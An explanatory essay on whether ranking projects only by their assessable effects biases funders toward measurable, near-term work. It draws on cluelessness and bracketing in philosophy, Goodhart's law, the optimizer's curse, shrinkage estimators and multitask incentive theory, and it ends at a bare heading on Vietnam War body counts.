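# Does evaluating only assessable effects favour near-term, measurable work?

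## What it means to evaluate only assessable effects

Restricted evaluation means ranking options by their assessable effects alone. An effect is assessable if the evaluator can estimate its sign (whether it does good or harm) and its rough size from evidence before having to decide. Charity evaluators, aid agencies and research funders all work this way to some degree, because nobody can trace all of a project's effects. Critics object that this steers money and effort towards work whose results come soon and can be counted, whether or not that work does the most good. Whether they are right depends partly on how particular funders behave and partly on how decision theory says a person should treat consequences she cannot assess at all. Philosophers have studied that second question through the example of a choice between two charities.

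### A malaria charity and a wish-granting charity

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) imagines a donor with a fixed sum to give. The Make-A-Wish Foundation, a US charity, grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for insecticide-treated bed nets, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa. GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, estimated in 2018 that saving a young child's life with these nets cost a little under $4,500 on average, so by that estimate the price of one wish would have saved more than one life.

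The donor's choice is easy if she counts only the children, but a saved life has further consequences. The philosopher Hilary Greaves traces some of them in *Cluelessness* (2016). A child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years and will probably go on to have children. Lower child mortality also changes birth rates in ways that are hard to estimate, so even the direction of the long-run change in population is uncertain. People disagree, with respectable arguments on each side, about whether a larger population would be good or bad. And when foreign donors pay for health care, citizens may press their own governments less hard to provide it. Any of these effects could outweigh the sixty years of life that the evaluators count.

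Greaves separates this predicament from ordinary unpredictability. Helping an old lady across the road might, through some absurd chain of events, bring a murderous dictator to power in the next century, but so might walking past her. The two possibilities are equally plausible, so they cancel when the agent works out what to expect. Bed nets are different because the donor has specific reasons to expect good remote effects, specific reasons to expect bad ones, and no agreed way of weighing them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Cluelessness in general means being unable to say whether an option's total effects are better than, worse than or equal to another's.

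*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) assigns stylised numbers to the case. The three beneficiaries are a child at risk of malaria, a sick child with a wish, and future generations, counted as a single beneficiary. How the future goes depends on whether the world runs down its natural resources.

| | Malaria charity | Wish charity |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 |
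| Value to the child with a wish | 0 | 1 |
| Value to the future if resources run out | −100 | −100 |
| Value to the future if they do not | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that resources run out | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.3 |

The last row gives a range because it describes a donor whose evidence does not single out one probability. She holds a set of probabilities, and she calls one option better only if it does at least as well on every probability in the set and strictly better on some. The wish charity's expected total is 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. The malaria charity's is 60 − 150*p*, where *p* is the chance that resources run out. That comes to 15 when *p* is 0.3 and −60 when *p* is 0.8. Since 6 lies between those two figures, the donor cannot rank the charities. The two totals are equal when *p* is 0.36, so a rise of six percentage points from 0.3 removes the malaria charity's lead. If she counts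 only the effects on the two children, the malaria charity scores 10 and the wish charity 1.

The published range for the malaria charity's risk, 0.3 to 0.8, needs correction because it never falls below the wish charity's 0.3. For future generations, the wish charity is therefore never worse and nearly always better, which is a case against the nets rather than a case of cluelessness. Kollin and colleagues treat the future as a beneficiary for whom neither charity comes out ahead, so the range must extend below 0.3. With a range of 0.2 to 0.8, for example, the malaria charity's total runs from −60 to 30 and the example works as they intend.

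### A shortcut or a principle

An evaluator can leave the future out of this calculation for two reasons. She may be using restricted evaluation as a shortcut, hoping that the assessable effects are a fair guide to which option has the better total effects. Or she may hold as a principle that effects she cannot assess should not count in the decision.

Evaluating only assessable effects works as a shortcut if, as Greaves puts it, adding the omitted effects would not reverse the ranking. Philosophers have offered two general reasons to think it would not. One is that effects die away with time, which G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 and J. J. C. Smart compared in 1973 to ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that even a trivial delay to other people's journeys can change which children they conceive, and each of those children then has a lifetime of further effects. The other reason is that a great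 many remote effects, some good and some bad, must roughly cancel. But random effects tend to add up to a larger total as their number grows, as in a random walk: if a person takes *n* steps, each forwards or backwards with equal chance, her expected distance from the start grows with the square root of *n*. Greaves does accept that the symmetrical kind of unforeseeable effect contributes nothing to *expected* value, which is enough to justify the shortcut for the old lady at the kerb but not for the bed nets.

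Charity evaluators who rank by good done per dollar are using the shortcut, because they mean the ranking to reflect all the good done. The difference between the shortcut and the principle matters if they learn that the omitted effects are enormous and that nobody can tell whether those effects are good or bad overall. The principle would still stand, but the shortcut would fail because the ranking could no longer be relied on to reflect all the good done.

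### Bracketing

Until recently the principle was more of an intuition than a theory. Kollin and colleagues try to supply the theory, which they call bracketing. When a donor cannot rank two options by their total effects, she sets aside, or "brackets", the beneficiaries for whom she cannot rank them and decides based on the rest. In the repaired example she brackets future generations and gives to the malaria charity. Kollin and colleagues present bracketing as a rival to the orthodox rule of maximising expected total value, not as a rough method for following it, so showing that a donor who brackets sometimes misses the highest total would not be an objection.

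The theory has two versions, and the choice between them affects how evaluators should work. In the bottom-up version, the donor considers beneficiaries one at a time and excludes each one for whom she is clueless about which option is better. In the top-down version, she looks for the largest *groups* for which she can rank the options and chooses what is best for those groups. Kollin and colleagues show the difference with three people and an event of wholly unknown probability. Option A gives 1 to the first person and 10 to the second if the event happens, or to the third if it does not. Option B gives nothing to the first person and 20 to the third if the event happens, or to the second if it does not. Option B always produces 20 in total and option A always 11, but the donor can't tell which option is better for the second person or for the third. A bottom-up donor therefore excludes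 both and picks A because it gives the first person 1 more. Kollin and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the top-down version.

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay, defends the bottom-up verdict by arguing that only the first person could complain about the choice, since neither of the others has a settled interest in A or in B. That may be a good account of what people owe one another, but it is a poor reason for a funder who cares about total welfare to accept a certain loss of nine units. The example also shows that effects nobody can assess individually may be easy to assess together, so an evaluator who excludes each one for lack of evidence can discard a total she knew.

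Bracketing tends to favour near-term work because, as Kollin and colleagues put it, people are "generally" more clueless about distant effects than about close ones. They contrast their view with longtermism, which holds, roughly, that the most important effects of our actions are those on the far future. Greaves and William MacAskill, defending longtermism in 2021, thought that no plausible degree of imprecision would undermine it. They wrote that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which efforts to reduce risks from AI save as little as 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues call this unjustified confidence. They grant that some outcomes, such as human extinction, may be plainly bad in the long run, but they doubt that anyone can tell whether a given action makes such outcomes less likely. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and so lead to a first strike,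 and research on new pathogens meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a weapon. There are also possibilities that no one has thought of, and there is no principled way to decide how much probability to reserve for them.

The theory has unsolved problems. It can rank options in a circle, with A below B, B below C and C below A, though Kollin and colleagues argue that a donor can still choose sensibly. They concede that their version for decisions made over time may fail to recommend gathering information that would make an unassessable effect assessable, even when gathering it is plainly the right choice. This gap is serious because funders constantly face that choice.

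Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the four co-authors, has raised a deeper doubt elsewhere, which Impartial Partially quotes. A donor might say she is confident about the lives the nets save and clueless about everything else. She could equally say she is confident that the nets make some vast and happy future slightly less likely, by raising the risk of extinction, and clueless about everything else, including the lives saved. Until somebody shows that one way of dividing up the effects is right, she can conclude either for or against the nets. Impartial Partially proposes dividing them by person, taking each person's whole prospects together. Kollin and colleagues lean towards dividing them by regions of space and time, partly because our choices affect who will exist in the future. It is hard to see why anyone should care about a region as such, though regions do make the effects easier to tally.

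### Greaves's five responses

In a talk to students, Greaves (2020) described five responses to cluelessness. One is to improve the analysis, as GiveWell has done. Its 2012 analysis of the Against Malaria Foundation counted little besides deaths of children under five. The 2020 version also covered non-fatal illness, stillbirths and savings on treatment, along with the harms of lost immunity and growing resistance among mosquitoes. Greaves applauds this work but thinks it only slightly extends what we know. GiveWell's analysts still had no estimate of population size many generations later.

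A donor could also give up on effective altruism, the movement that tries to find and fund whatever does the most good, and pay off the mortgage instead. Greaves finds this reaction common and understandable but hopes it is mistaken. Or the donor could make bolder estimates, putting a best guess on every consequence to the end of time. Greaves admits to "profound discomfort" with this option. A donor who guesses that a larger population is good would spend a fifth of her salary on enlarging it, knowing that she could as easily have guessed the opposite. If a second donor did guess the opposite, their donations would cancel out.

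The fourth response is to ignore whatever one cannot even estimate, which is restricted evaluation adopted knowingly. Greaves finds this tempting but thinks it is wrong. She compares it to looking under the lamppost and ignoring the darkness because one cannot see into it. Earlier in the talk, she described a button that would set off a nuclear explosion in two thousand years and kill millions. Anyone who knew what the button did would have an overwhelming reason not to press it, so distance in time does not make an effect matter less. But the example does not show how to treat effects that people cannot foresee, so a defender of bracketing can accept it.

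Greaves tentatively favours the fifth response, "go longtermist". If most of the value of bed nets lies in remote effects of unknown sign, a donor who cares about all effects should look for projects whose remote effects are easier to predict. Greaves suggests reducing the chance of human extinction, or improving political institutions that are likely to last. Kollin and colleagues start from the same ignorance about bed nets but recommend the opposite use of the money. They and Greaves disagree about whether any available project has long-run effects that a person can predict well enough to know that they are good.

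### Streetlights, McNamara and measurability

The complaint is older outside philosophy, where one of its names is the streetlight effect. This means searching where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. The New Republic's *Big Data's Streetlight Effect* recounts the joke behind the name, in which a drunk looks for his lost wallet under a streetlight instead of where he thinks he dropped it, "because the light is better here". Khurana (2023), in *Streetlight Effects*, applies the idea to medical research, where scientists use convenient data and surrogate markers, which are early measurements that stand in for the outcome that matters. Khurana thinks they do this because it is low-risk, and that it slows medical progress in the long run.

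The McNamara fallacy, named after the US defence secretary Robert McNamara, is the progression, usually described in four steps, from measuring what is easy to measure to believing that what is not measured is unimportant or non-existent. Measurability bias is a systematic tendency to choose options with more assessable effects over options with higher expected total value. Because this bias concerns choices rather than beliefs, a foundation can show it without committing the fallacy. Its staff may believe that the unmeasured effects are large and still repeatedly fund the project with clearly measured results because they can defend that choice to the board.

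The joke doesn't quite fit the donor in Mogensen's example. The drunk knows roughly where the wallet is and could walk over and feel around for it. The donor doesn't know whether the long-run effects of bed nets are good or bad, and on Kollin and colleagues' view she has nothing better to go on than the effects she can assess. The comparison fits best when a funder could learn about the neglected effects at reasonable cost and does not try.

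Critics often pair "short-term" with "measurable". Giving What We Can's *Do effective altruists only value short-term, measurable outcomes?* (2021) replies that many people in the movement also care about outcomes that are harder to measure and support work towards systemic change. The two properties tend to occur together because, as Greaves points out, nobody can run a randomised controlled trial, which assigns a programme by chance and compares those who got it with those who did not, and then wait a hundred years for the result. But an effect can also be near-term and hard to measure, or distant and predictable. If foreign-funded clinics weaken people's will to lobby their own government, that may happen within a year or two, and an evaluator would still struggle to detect it. The button in Greaves's talk has an effect that is two thousand years away and, by stipulation, perfectly known.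 In *Cluelessness*, Greaves notes that foreseeable effects need not be close in time or space, and Kollin and colleagues reject discounting the future as a substitute for bracketing partly because a person can be more clueless about an earlier effect than about a later one. A funder who wants numbers may therefore back a slow project with a reliable forecast, and one who wants quick results may back work that nobody can measure, so evidence that a funder has one preference is not evidence that it has the other.

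The Effective Altruism Forum post *Measurability is doubly important in animal advocacy* defends measurement against the common charge of measurability bias. It argues that intuition is a very poor guide to which charities work, that charities differ a hundredfold in effectiveness, and that measuring is how donors find out about failures and stop funding them. If that is right, a funder who relaxes her standards of evidence to escape measurability bias may lose more through bad guesses than she gains. The argument supports measuring wherever possible, but it leaves open how to treat a project that no one can measure.

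### Where bias can enter

Before anyone funds a project, someone has to propose it, and an evaluator has to decide to examine it and then rank it against others. A preference for projects with assessable effects can influence any of these decisions.

The best evidence about the proposing stage comes from research on exploration. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, model a group of people who choose among projects of unknown value over two rounds. After the first round, everyone sees what each chosen project was worth, so one person's experiment informs all the others. Suppose there are five projects, each with a 60 per cent chance of being worth nothing, a 20 per cent chance of being worth 5 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 10. With no data, the group tries all five in the first round and moves to the best one in the second,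 and each member can expect about 11 in total. Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 5. An untried project is worth only 3 on average, and the chance of finding a 10 to use again in the second round does not make up the difference. Everyone therefore takes the safe 5 twice and ends with 10, about 1 less than they could expect with no data, even though the information was true and relevant and they all reasoned correctly.

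Hoelzemann and colleagues then ran the game online with human players. Compared with revealing nothing, revealing the value of a middling project cut the group's payoffs by 5 per cent and the chance of finding the best project by 56 per cent. They also examined the search for genes behind 3,864 diseases. Where scientists had found a promising but second-rate gene before 2000, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than where early work had found only weak candidates. Because early findings are not random, the team also used the overlap between human and mouse genes, which makes some human genes cheaper to study for reasons unrelated to their importance, and the result held. Competition between researchers weakened the effect. The cause is free-riding, since each person would rather someone else did the exploring. Nobody in the model overrates the project whose value is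 known or underrates the others, so a field can concentrate on known projects without any single funder making a mistake, and training funders to think harder about unmeasured effects would not fix this.

The evaluator next decides what to examine. If she considers only programmes that have been tested in a randomised trial, she never assesses a lobbying campaign. Even if she ranks the programmes on her list fairly, the list will still be skewed towards work that can be tested in trials.

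Restricted evaluation in the strict sense happens at the ranking stage. The evaluator compares options but leaves out part of what each would do, as GiveWell did when it compared the Against Malaria Foundation with other charities on child deaths alone. Whether this distorts the ranking depends on how the omitted effects differ between the options. If they are much the same for all of them, leaving them out does no harm. If a foundation's grants went mostly to measurable work, we can't tell from that alone which stage was responsible, or whether anything went wrong, since the measurable projects may have been the best ones.

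### What would count as bias

A choice is biased if it departs from some standard in a consistent direction, and philosophers disagree about the standard. Some think a rational funder must assign one probability to each possible outcome, which gives each project a single expected total value. Measurability bias is then a straightforward error in which the funder keeps picking projects with lower expected value because she can document more of that value. Most critics seem to have this standard in mind.

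A funder whose evidence supports only a range of probabilities is harder to fault. In the case of the two charities, neither has the higher expected total across that whole range, so she has not passed over a higher total by choosing either one. Mogensen considers a permissive rule for such cases, under which a person may choose any option unless some alternative has greater expected value on every probability she takes seriously. Under that rule, she may give to either charity. If she always gives to the measurable one, she may be acting out of habit, but she breaks no requirement.

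If bracketing is correct, the near-term choice is right, and a donor who rejected it because of remote, inscrutable effects would be making a mistake. A critic therefore cannot conclude that a funder is biased just because it ignores effects it cannot assess. The critic must also show either that someone could have known whether those effects were good or bad overall, or that bracketing is wrong.

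The first of these is often more promising, because bracketing sets aside only the effects that leave the comparison between two options unsettled. It doesn't justify dropping an effect merely because no trial has measured it or because its size is vague. Suppose a reform would help some group by an amount between 1 and 1,000, and no reasonable person thinks it could hurt them. The size of this effect is too uncertain for it to count as assessable, so an evaluator who insists on a usable estimate will leave it out. A donor who brackets has no reason to leave it out, since the group is better off with the reform on every probability she takes seriously.

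## When leaving out unassessed effects changes the ranking

Leaving an effect out of an evaluation does no harm if the same project would rank first with it included. Let a project's total value be V = M + U, where M is the value of the effects the evaluator can assess and U is the value of all the others. Suppose for now that U has an expected value, as it must for anyone who thinks a rational funder assigns a probability to every outcome. The evaluator leaves U out because she can't support an estimate of it with the kind of evidence she has for M.

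Suppose a foundation is choosing between two projects that cost the same. One runs clinics (service delivery) and the other campaigns to change how the government pays for clinics (policy reform).

| | M | Expected U | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service delivery | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Policy reform | 4 | 12 | 16 |

Ranking by M picks service delivery, and the foundation gives up 4 units of expected value. In general, call the project with the higher M project A and its rival B. B is better overall if M(B) + E[U(B)] is greater than M(A) + E[U(A)], where E[ ] means expected value. Rearranging gives the condition for a reversal:

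E[U(B)] − E[U(A)] > M(A) − M(B)

Leaving out U changes the ranking only if B's lead in expected U exceeds A's lead in M. Here B leads by 10 in expected U and A leads by 6 in M, so the foundation loses 4.

The condition depends only on differences between the projects, so a large U does not by itself change the ranking. If both projects had an expected U of 1,000, their totals would be 1,010 and 1,004, and ranking by M would still give the right answer. Showing that an evaluator ignored 99 per cent of a project's value is therefore not enough to show that she chose badly. But a small omission can reverse the ranking when the M scores are close. With scores of 10 and 9.5, the second project would have the higher total if its expected U were more than 0.5 above the first's.

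### Choosing from a longer list

Funders usually rank many projects at once, so it matters how M and U vary together across the list. Suppose there are four projects, and U tends to be lower where M is higher. U might fall by 1 for every 3 that M rises, or by 5 for every 3.

| M | U, gentle fall | V | U, steep fall | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| 7 | 11 | 18 | 7 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 12 |
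| 13 | 9 | 22 | −3 | 10 |

M and U are negatively correlated in both cases. With the gentle fall, the project with the highest M is still the best, though its overall lead is smaller than its lead in M. With the steep fall, that project is the worst. In the steep case, a foundation choosing by M from the first three projects would pick the third and lose 4 units, and adding the fourth to its list would raise the loss to 6. Choosing projects with higher M lowers total value when U falls by more than one unit for each unit that M rises. Real projects would scatter around these lines, so even with a gentle fall, ranking by M would sometimes miss the best project. Andrew Natsios, a former head of the US aid agency USAID, has claimed that the most measurable aid programmes are the least transformational. Whether ranking by M would favour the wrong programmes in that case also depends on how steeply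 U falls as M rises.

Researchers studying Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it, have examined what happens when this selection becomes extreme. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), define the discrepancy as the measure minus the true goal, which is M − V, or −U, in the notation used here. Majka and El-Mhamdi, in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), look only at cases where the measure exceeds some threshold, and keep raising the threshold. As it rises, the expected value of the goal may climb to its maximum, stay below some lower ceiling (the weak form of the law), or sink to its minimum (the strong form).

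Which of these happens depends heavily on how common extreme discrepancies are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that as extreme discrepancies become more common relative to extreme values of the goal, selecting on the measure goes from helpful to useless and then to harmful. A funder could then find that the projects with the very highest scores on M mostly have terrible unassessed effects. However, these results are about limits, and a foundation choosing among twenty proposals may never get close to one.

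### The optimizer's curse

A funder who estimates U as well as possible and adds that rough guess to firm estimates can still do worse than one who ignores U. James Smith and Robert Winkler described the reason in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse.

Suppose an evaluator compares three projects that are all worth zero. Her estimates are unbiased, so their errors average zero, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. If she picks the project with the highest estimate, she will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average, because this choice favours projects with positive errors. With thirty projects the average overestimate is about 2, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

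The overestimate is smaller when the projects' true values differ more. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed a simulation error that had made the overestimate seem to shrink too fast as those differences grew. If the true values of three projects are one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the evaluator picks the best project 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and she picks the best project 98 per cent of the time.

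The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is over-optimism about the chosen option and doesn't mean the choice was bad. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest one is still the best bet. The choice gets worse when some estimates are much noisier than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One box has a reliable label of 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels have large random errors and range from 36 to 60. Someone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

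She makes two errors: she overestimates the value of the box she chooses, and she fails to choose the best one. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes these errors in randomised experiments. Her estimate is 15 coins too high for the box she chose and 10 too high for the best box available, so she lost 5 coins by choosing the wrong box. A funder whose grants disappoint has evidence of the first error, but may still have chosen the best project on offer.

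In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the pseudonymous writer titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among fifteen "grounded" and fifteen "speculative" projects. The true effects of both kinds were drawn from the same distribution, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. The errors in the evaluator's estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the grounded projects and 200 for the speculative ones. Over ten thousand runs, an evaluator who picked the project with the highest estimate chose a speculative one 93 per cent of the time, and most of those choices were wrong. She would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative projects. So restricted evaluation can beat naively counting everything, even for someone who cares only about the total effect.

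As titotal points out, this result depends on two assumptions, that speculative projects are no better on average than grounded ones and that their true effects vary no more widely.

### Shrinkage

The usual correction is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards a prior expectation and pulls noisier estimates more strongly. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, introduces it with restaurant reviews in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011). Most people would trust an average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews over an average of 5 stars from three. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate turned that instinct into a formula by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all with the site's average score, then 3.66. By the same formula, the restaurant with three reviews would score about 4.0 and the one with 200 about 4.7.

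For charities, Karnofsky assumes that true values and estimation errors both follow normal distributions. The adjusted value is then

prior mean + *w* × (estimate − prior mean)

where *w* = (prior spread)² / [(prior spread)² + (error)²], and both spread and error are standard deviations. Suppose projects of the relevant kind are worth 5 on average, with a spread of 10. One project has a solid estimate of 12 and another has a speculative estimate of 60.

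| Estimate | Error | Weight *w* | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 0.96 | 11.7 |
| 60 | 30 | 0.10 | 10.5 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.20 | 16.0 |

A project whose speculative estimate is five times as high as another project's solid estimate ranks below it if the speculative estimate's error is 30 and above it if the error is 20. The two projects tie at an error of about 27. Two analysts could agree on both estimates and still recommend different projects because they disagree about how much to trust the speculative one.

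The prior matters just as much. If speculative projects vary more, with a spread of 20 instead of 10, the estimate of 60 with an error of 30 becomes 21.9 and easily ranks first. titotal therefore argues that the ratio of error to true spread matters, not the amount of uncertainty alone. Some people think most policy campaigns achieve nothing and a few achieve an enormous amount. If they are right, a funder who discounts campaigns using the spread she has observed among clinics will discount them too much.

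Karnofsky uses the same formula to explain why extravagant claims deserve little weight. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X with an error also equal to X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). This is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. Bigger claims count for less here only because the error grows in step with the claim. If the error stayed at 10 while the claim rose from 10 to 100, the adjusted value would rise from about 0.1 to about 1.

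Leaving U out in effect sets it to zero, whereas shrinking a worthless estimate of U replaces it with the average for projects of that kind, which may be well above zero. In the clinic example, policy reform wins if its U is more than 8. Suppose that the 12 in the table was a raw estimate and that comparable reforms have an average U of 2. Reform then wins only if the weight on the estimate is above 0.6. If the estimate's error is as large as the true spread among reforms, the weight is 0.5 and the adjusted U is 7. Reform's total is then 11, compared with 12 for service delivery, so the foundation was right to choose service delivery.

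Muehlhauser calls this solution "rather straightforward", but Coverage Critic (2019), a blog, disagrees. The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to supply the prior. Karnofsky asks whether a deworming charity should be compared with the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and notes that nobody has these averages. titotal explains that the spread of true effects is also hard to find, because evaluators see only estimates, which mix true differences with errors. If several estimates share a mistake, the curse is weaker and a standard correction will overshoot.

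These difficulties are smaller for a company that runs many similar experiments. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) evaluated a form of shrinkage at Meta and found that it produced less bias and more reliable error ranges than existing methods. A foundation considering its first policy campaign has no such record of past results to learn from.

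### When U is only a range

Sometimes nobody can give U a single expected value, even a heavily shrunk one. The evaluator can then use the reversal condition to work out what they need to find out. Service delivery has a total of 12 and policy reform has an M of 4, so they need to know whether reform's U is more or less than 8. Even a very wide range for U is enough to rank the two if it lies entirely above or below 8. Reform ranks higher if the range is 9 to 300, and service delivery ranks higher if it is −50 to 7.

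The ranking is hard to settle when the range for U includes 8, as a range of 0 to 24 does. Using the midpoint, 12, would favour reform, but it assumes that U is as likely to be above 12 as below it. If the evaluator has no grounds for that assumption, she cannot rank the projects by expected total. She might choose the project with the better worst case, which is service delivery, use a rule such as bracketing to set the disputed effects aside, or pay for a study. The study would only need to show whether U is above or below 8.

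Evaluators can also make the problem look worse than it is by giving each project its own range. Suppose both projects save children's lives, and part of U depends on whether a larger population is good or bad. The value of that shared part, *z*, could be anywhere between −100 and 100. Service delivery's U is *z* + 2 and reform's is *z* + 12. Their separate ranges, −98 to 102 and −88 to 112, overlap almost completely. But reform is better by 4 whatever the value of *z*, so the uncertainty about population doesn't affect the choice.

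A funder may feel that an estimate based on weak reasoning deserves less weight than the same estimate based on firm evidence, even after shrinkage. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* defends this view for a probability of 50 per cent that has already received a Bayesian adjustment. In strict expected-value terms, no further discount is justified, because the adjustment should already reflect the weakness of the reasoning. A second discount makes sense only if it covers something the first one missed, such as a mistake in the model itself. Otherwise the funder counts the same doubt twice, and she will do so more often for projects whose effects are hard to measure, which can produce the bias that critics describe.

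### Searching under the lamp

The drunk in the joke who searches for his keys under the streetlight may be right to start there, even if the keys are probably somewhere else. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that they are under the lamp and a 0.8 chance that they are in the dark. A single look in the right place finds them with probability 0.9 under the lamp and 0.1 in the dark. His chance of finding them on the first look is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 if he searches under the lamp and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if he searches in the dark, so he should start under the lamp.

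His mistake would be to stay there. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, sets out the rule for finding a hidden object in the least expected time, which David Blackwell and, independently, a researcher named Black found in the 1960s. If *p* is the initial chance that the object is in a given place, *q* the chance of spotting it there on one look and *t* the time a look takes, then the *m*th look in that place has the index

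*p* × (1 − *q*)^(*m* − 1) × *q* / *t*

The searcher should always take the look with the highest index. If all looks take equally long, a second look under the lamp has an index of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.018, compared with 0.08 for a first look in the dark. After one failure under the lamp, the drunk should look fifteen times in the dark before returning to the lamp.

If a torch raised his chance of spotting the keys in the dark from 0.1 to 0.3, the first look there would have an index of 0.24, and he should start in the dark instead. For a researcher or funder, the torch might be a better way of studying policy campaigns. Whether to buy one is a separate decision from where to search with the tools at hand, and someone can choose the right place to search while neglecting the question of whether to buy a torch.

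The rule applies to one person who bears all the costs of the search. In Hoelzemann and colleagues' experiment, players could wait for others to explore, and the effect of information depended on how good the known project was. Revealing a high-value project improved results. Revealing a low-value one made no significant difference, because people soon moved on from it. Only revealing a middling project left the group worse off, because people settled for it and stopped exploring when there might still have been something better to find. In the genetic data, breakthroughs came an average of 2.8 years later for diseases with a middling early discovery.

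Funders also can't tell from their results whether they have found the best project, whereas the drunk looking for his keys under the streetlight knows when he has found them. A foundation that pays for well-measured clinics gets a good result on M every year, even if a better project was available elsewhere.

### Paying for what can be measured

So far M and U have been fixed for each project, but people paid for M may change what they do. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression, which the tests did not measure.

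The worker in the model has limited attention and divides it between tasks so that an extra hour brings the same reward in each. If one task earns a bonus and the other earns nothing, and an hour of either is equally tiring, she moves all her time to the first. This can happen even if she is neither lazy nor dishonest. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will happily do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and, within that amount, don't mind which tasks they do.

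Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a contractor renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not how much care he takes, and a job done with no care is worth nothing to her. Say the contractor is willing to work ten hours for a fixed wage. The owner can ask him to spend five hours on care and five on speed. If she offers a bonus for speed, he may work twelve hours, but he will spend all of them on speed and the job will be worthless. They prove that in this model the best contract has no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

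The result is less extreme when the tasks are imperfect substitutes. Leaving aside the cost of exposing the worker to risk, their formula for the best bonus is

bonus = *B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of an extra unit of measured and unmeasured work, and *d* is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. If *B*₁ is 4, *B*₂ is 6 and *d* is one half, the bonus should be 1, although the measured work is worth 4. But the tasks may help each other, as when teaching children to read makes it easier to teach them to think. If each extra unit of measured work added half a unit of unmeasured work, *d* would be minus one half and the bonus should be 7. So rewarding M does not always reduce U, and a critic needs a reason to think the two compete for the same time.

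Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a pattern in fast-food chains that fits the theory. Franchisees, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, kept at least 90 per cent of sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chains typically had no explicit incentive pay. On this account, a company gives its own managers weak incentives so that they won't pursue short-term sales at the expense of the restaurant's future. The comparison is suggestive, but franchisees and managers may differ in other ways.

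In the model, a funder's ranking can also do harm later by changing what charities do. A foundation might begin with projects whose M and U are unrelated, so ranking by M is a reasonable guide. If it then renews grants according to M, charities have a reason to move staff from unmeasured work to measured work. If they do, M rises and U falls, and the renewal rule has created the negative correlation that makes selecting on M harmful. The foundation would still see steady improvement in its records, because they track only M.

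Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is for the employer to give the easily measured work to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, on a fixed wage. A foundation could similarly fund clinics according to their results and fund policy work from a separate budget with its own way of judging success. The remedy works only if the tasks can be separated. A nurse who treats patients and also earns a village's trust, for example, cannot easily hand the second task to a colleague.

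### What a case must show

To show measurability bias, a critic has to name at least one alternative of similar cost that the funder could have chosen, and say how it compared with the work the funder chose on assessable effects. Without that comparison, nobody knows how large a gap in U was needed to reverse the ranking.

The critic then needs evidence that the gap in U was larger than the gap in M. The funder must have had that evidence, or been reasonably able to get it, when she decided, and it needs the same allowance for noise as any other estimate. Searching through a hundred rejected proposals for the one that went on to change a country gives weak evidence, because it picks the highest of a hundred results, which is the selection behind the optimizer's curse. The average result of all the rejected proposals would be much better evidence.

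Other explanations also make different predictions. A funder who starts with measurable work because it offers the best chance of success should move on when that work disappoints, and should be willing to pay for better ways of measuring the rest. If she does neither, habit or a need to defend her choices becomes a more likely explanation. If the problem is incentives, unrewarded work within projects should shrink as rewarded work grows, once the funder begins to reward results. Testing this requires a record of the unrewarded work, which is often missing.

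Finally, a bias has to be systematic. Any funder who makes enough decisions will sometimes reject the better project, and some of those mistakes will favour speculative work. The critic has to show that mistakes in favour of measurable projects lose more value in total than mistakes in favour of speculative ones. The difference, divided by the number of decisions, is the size of the bias.

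## The Vietnam War: body counts and hamlet scores

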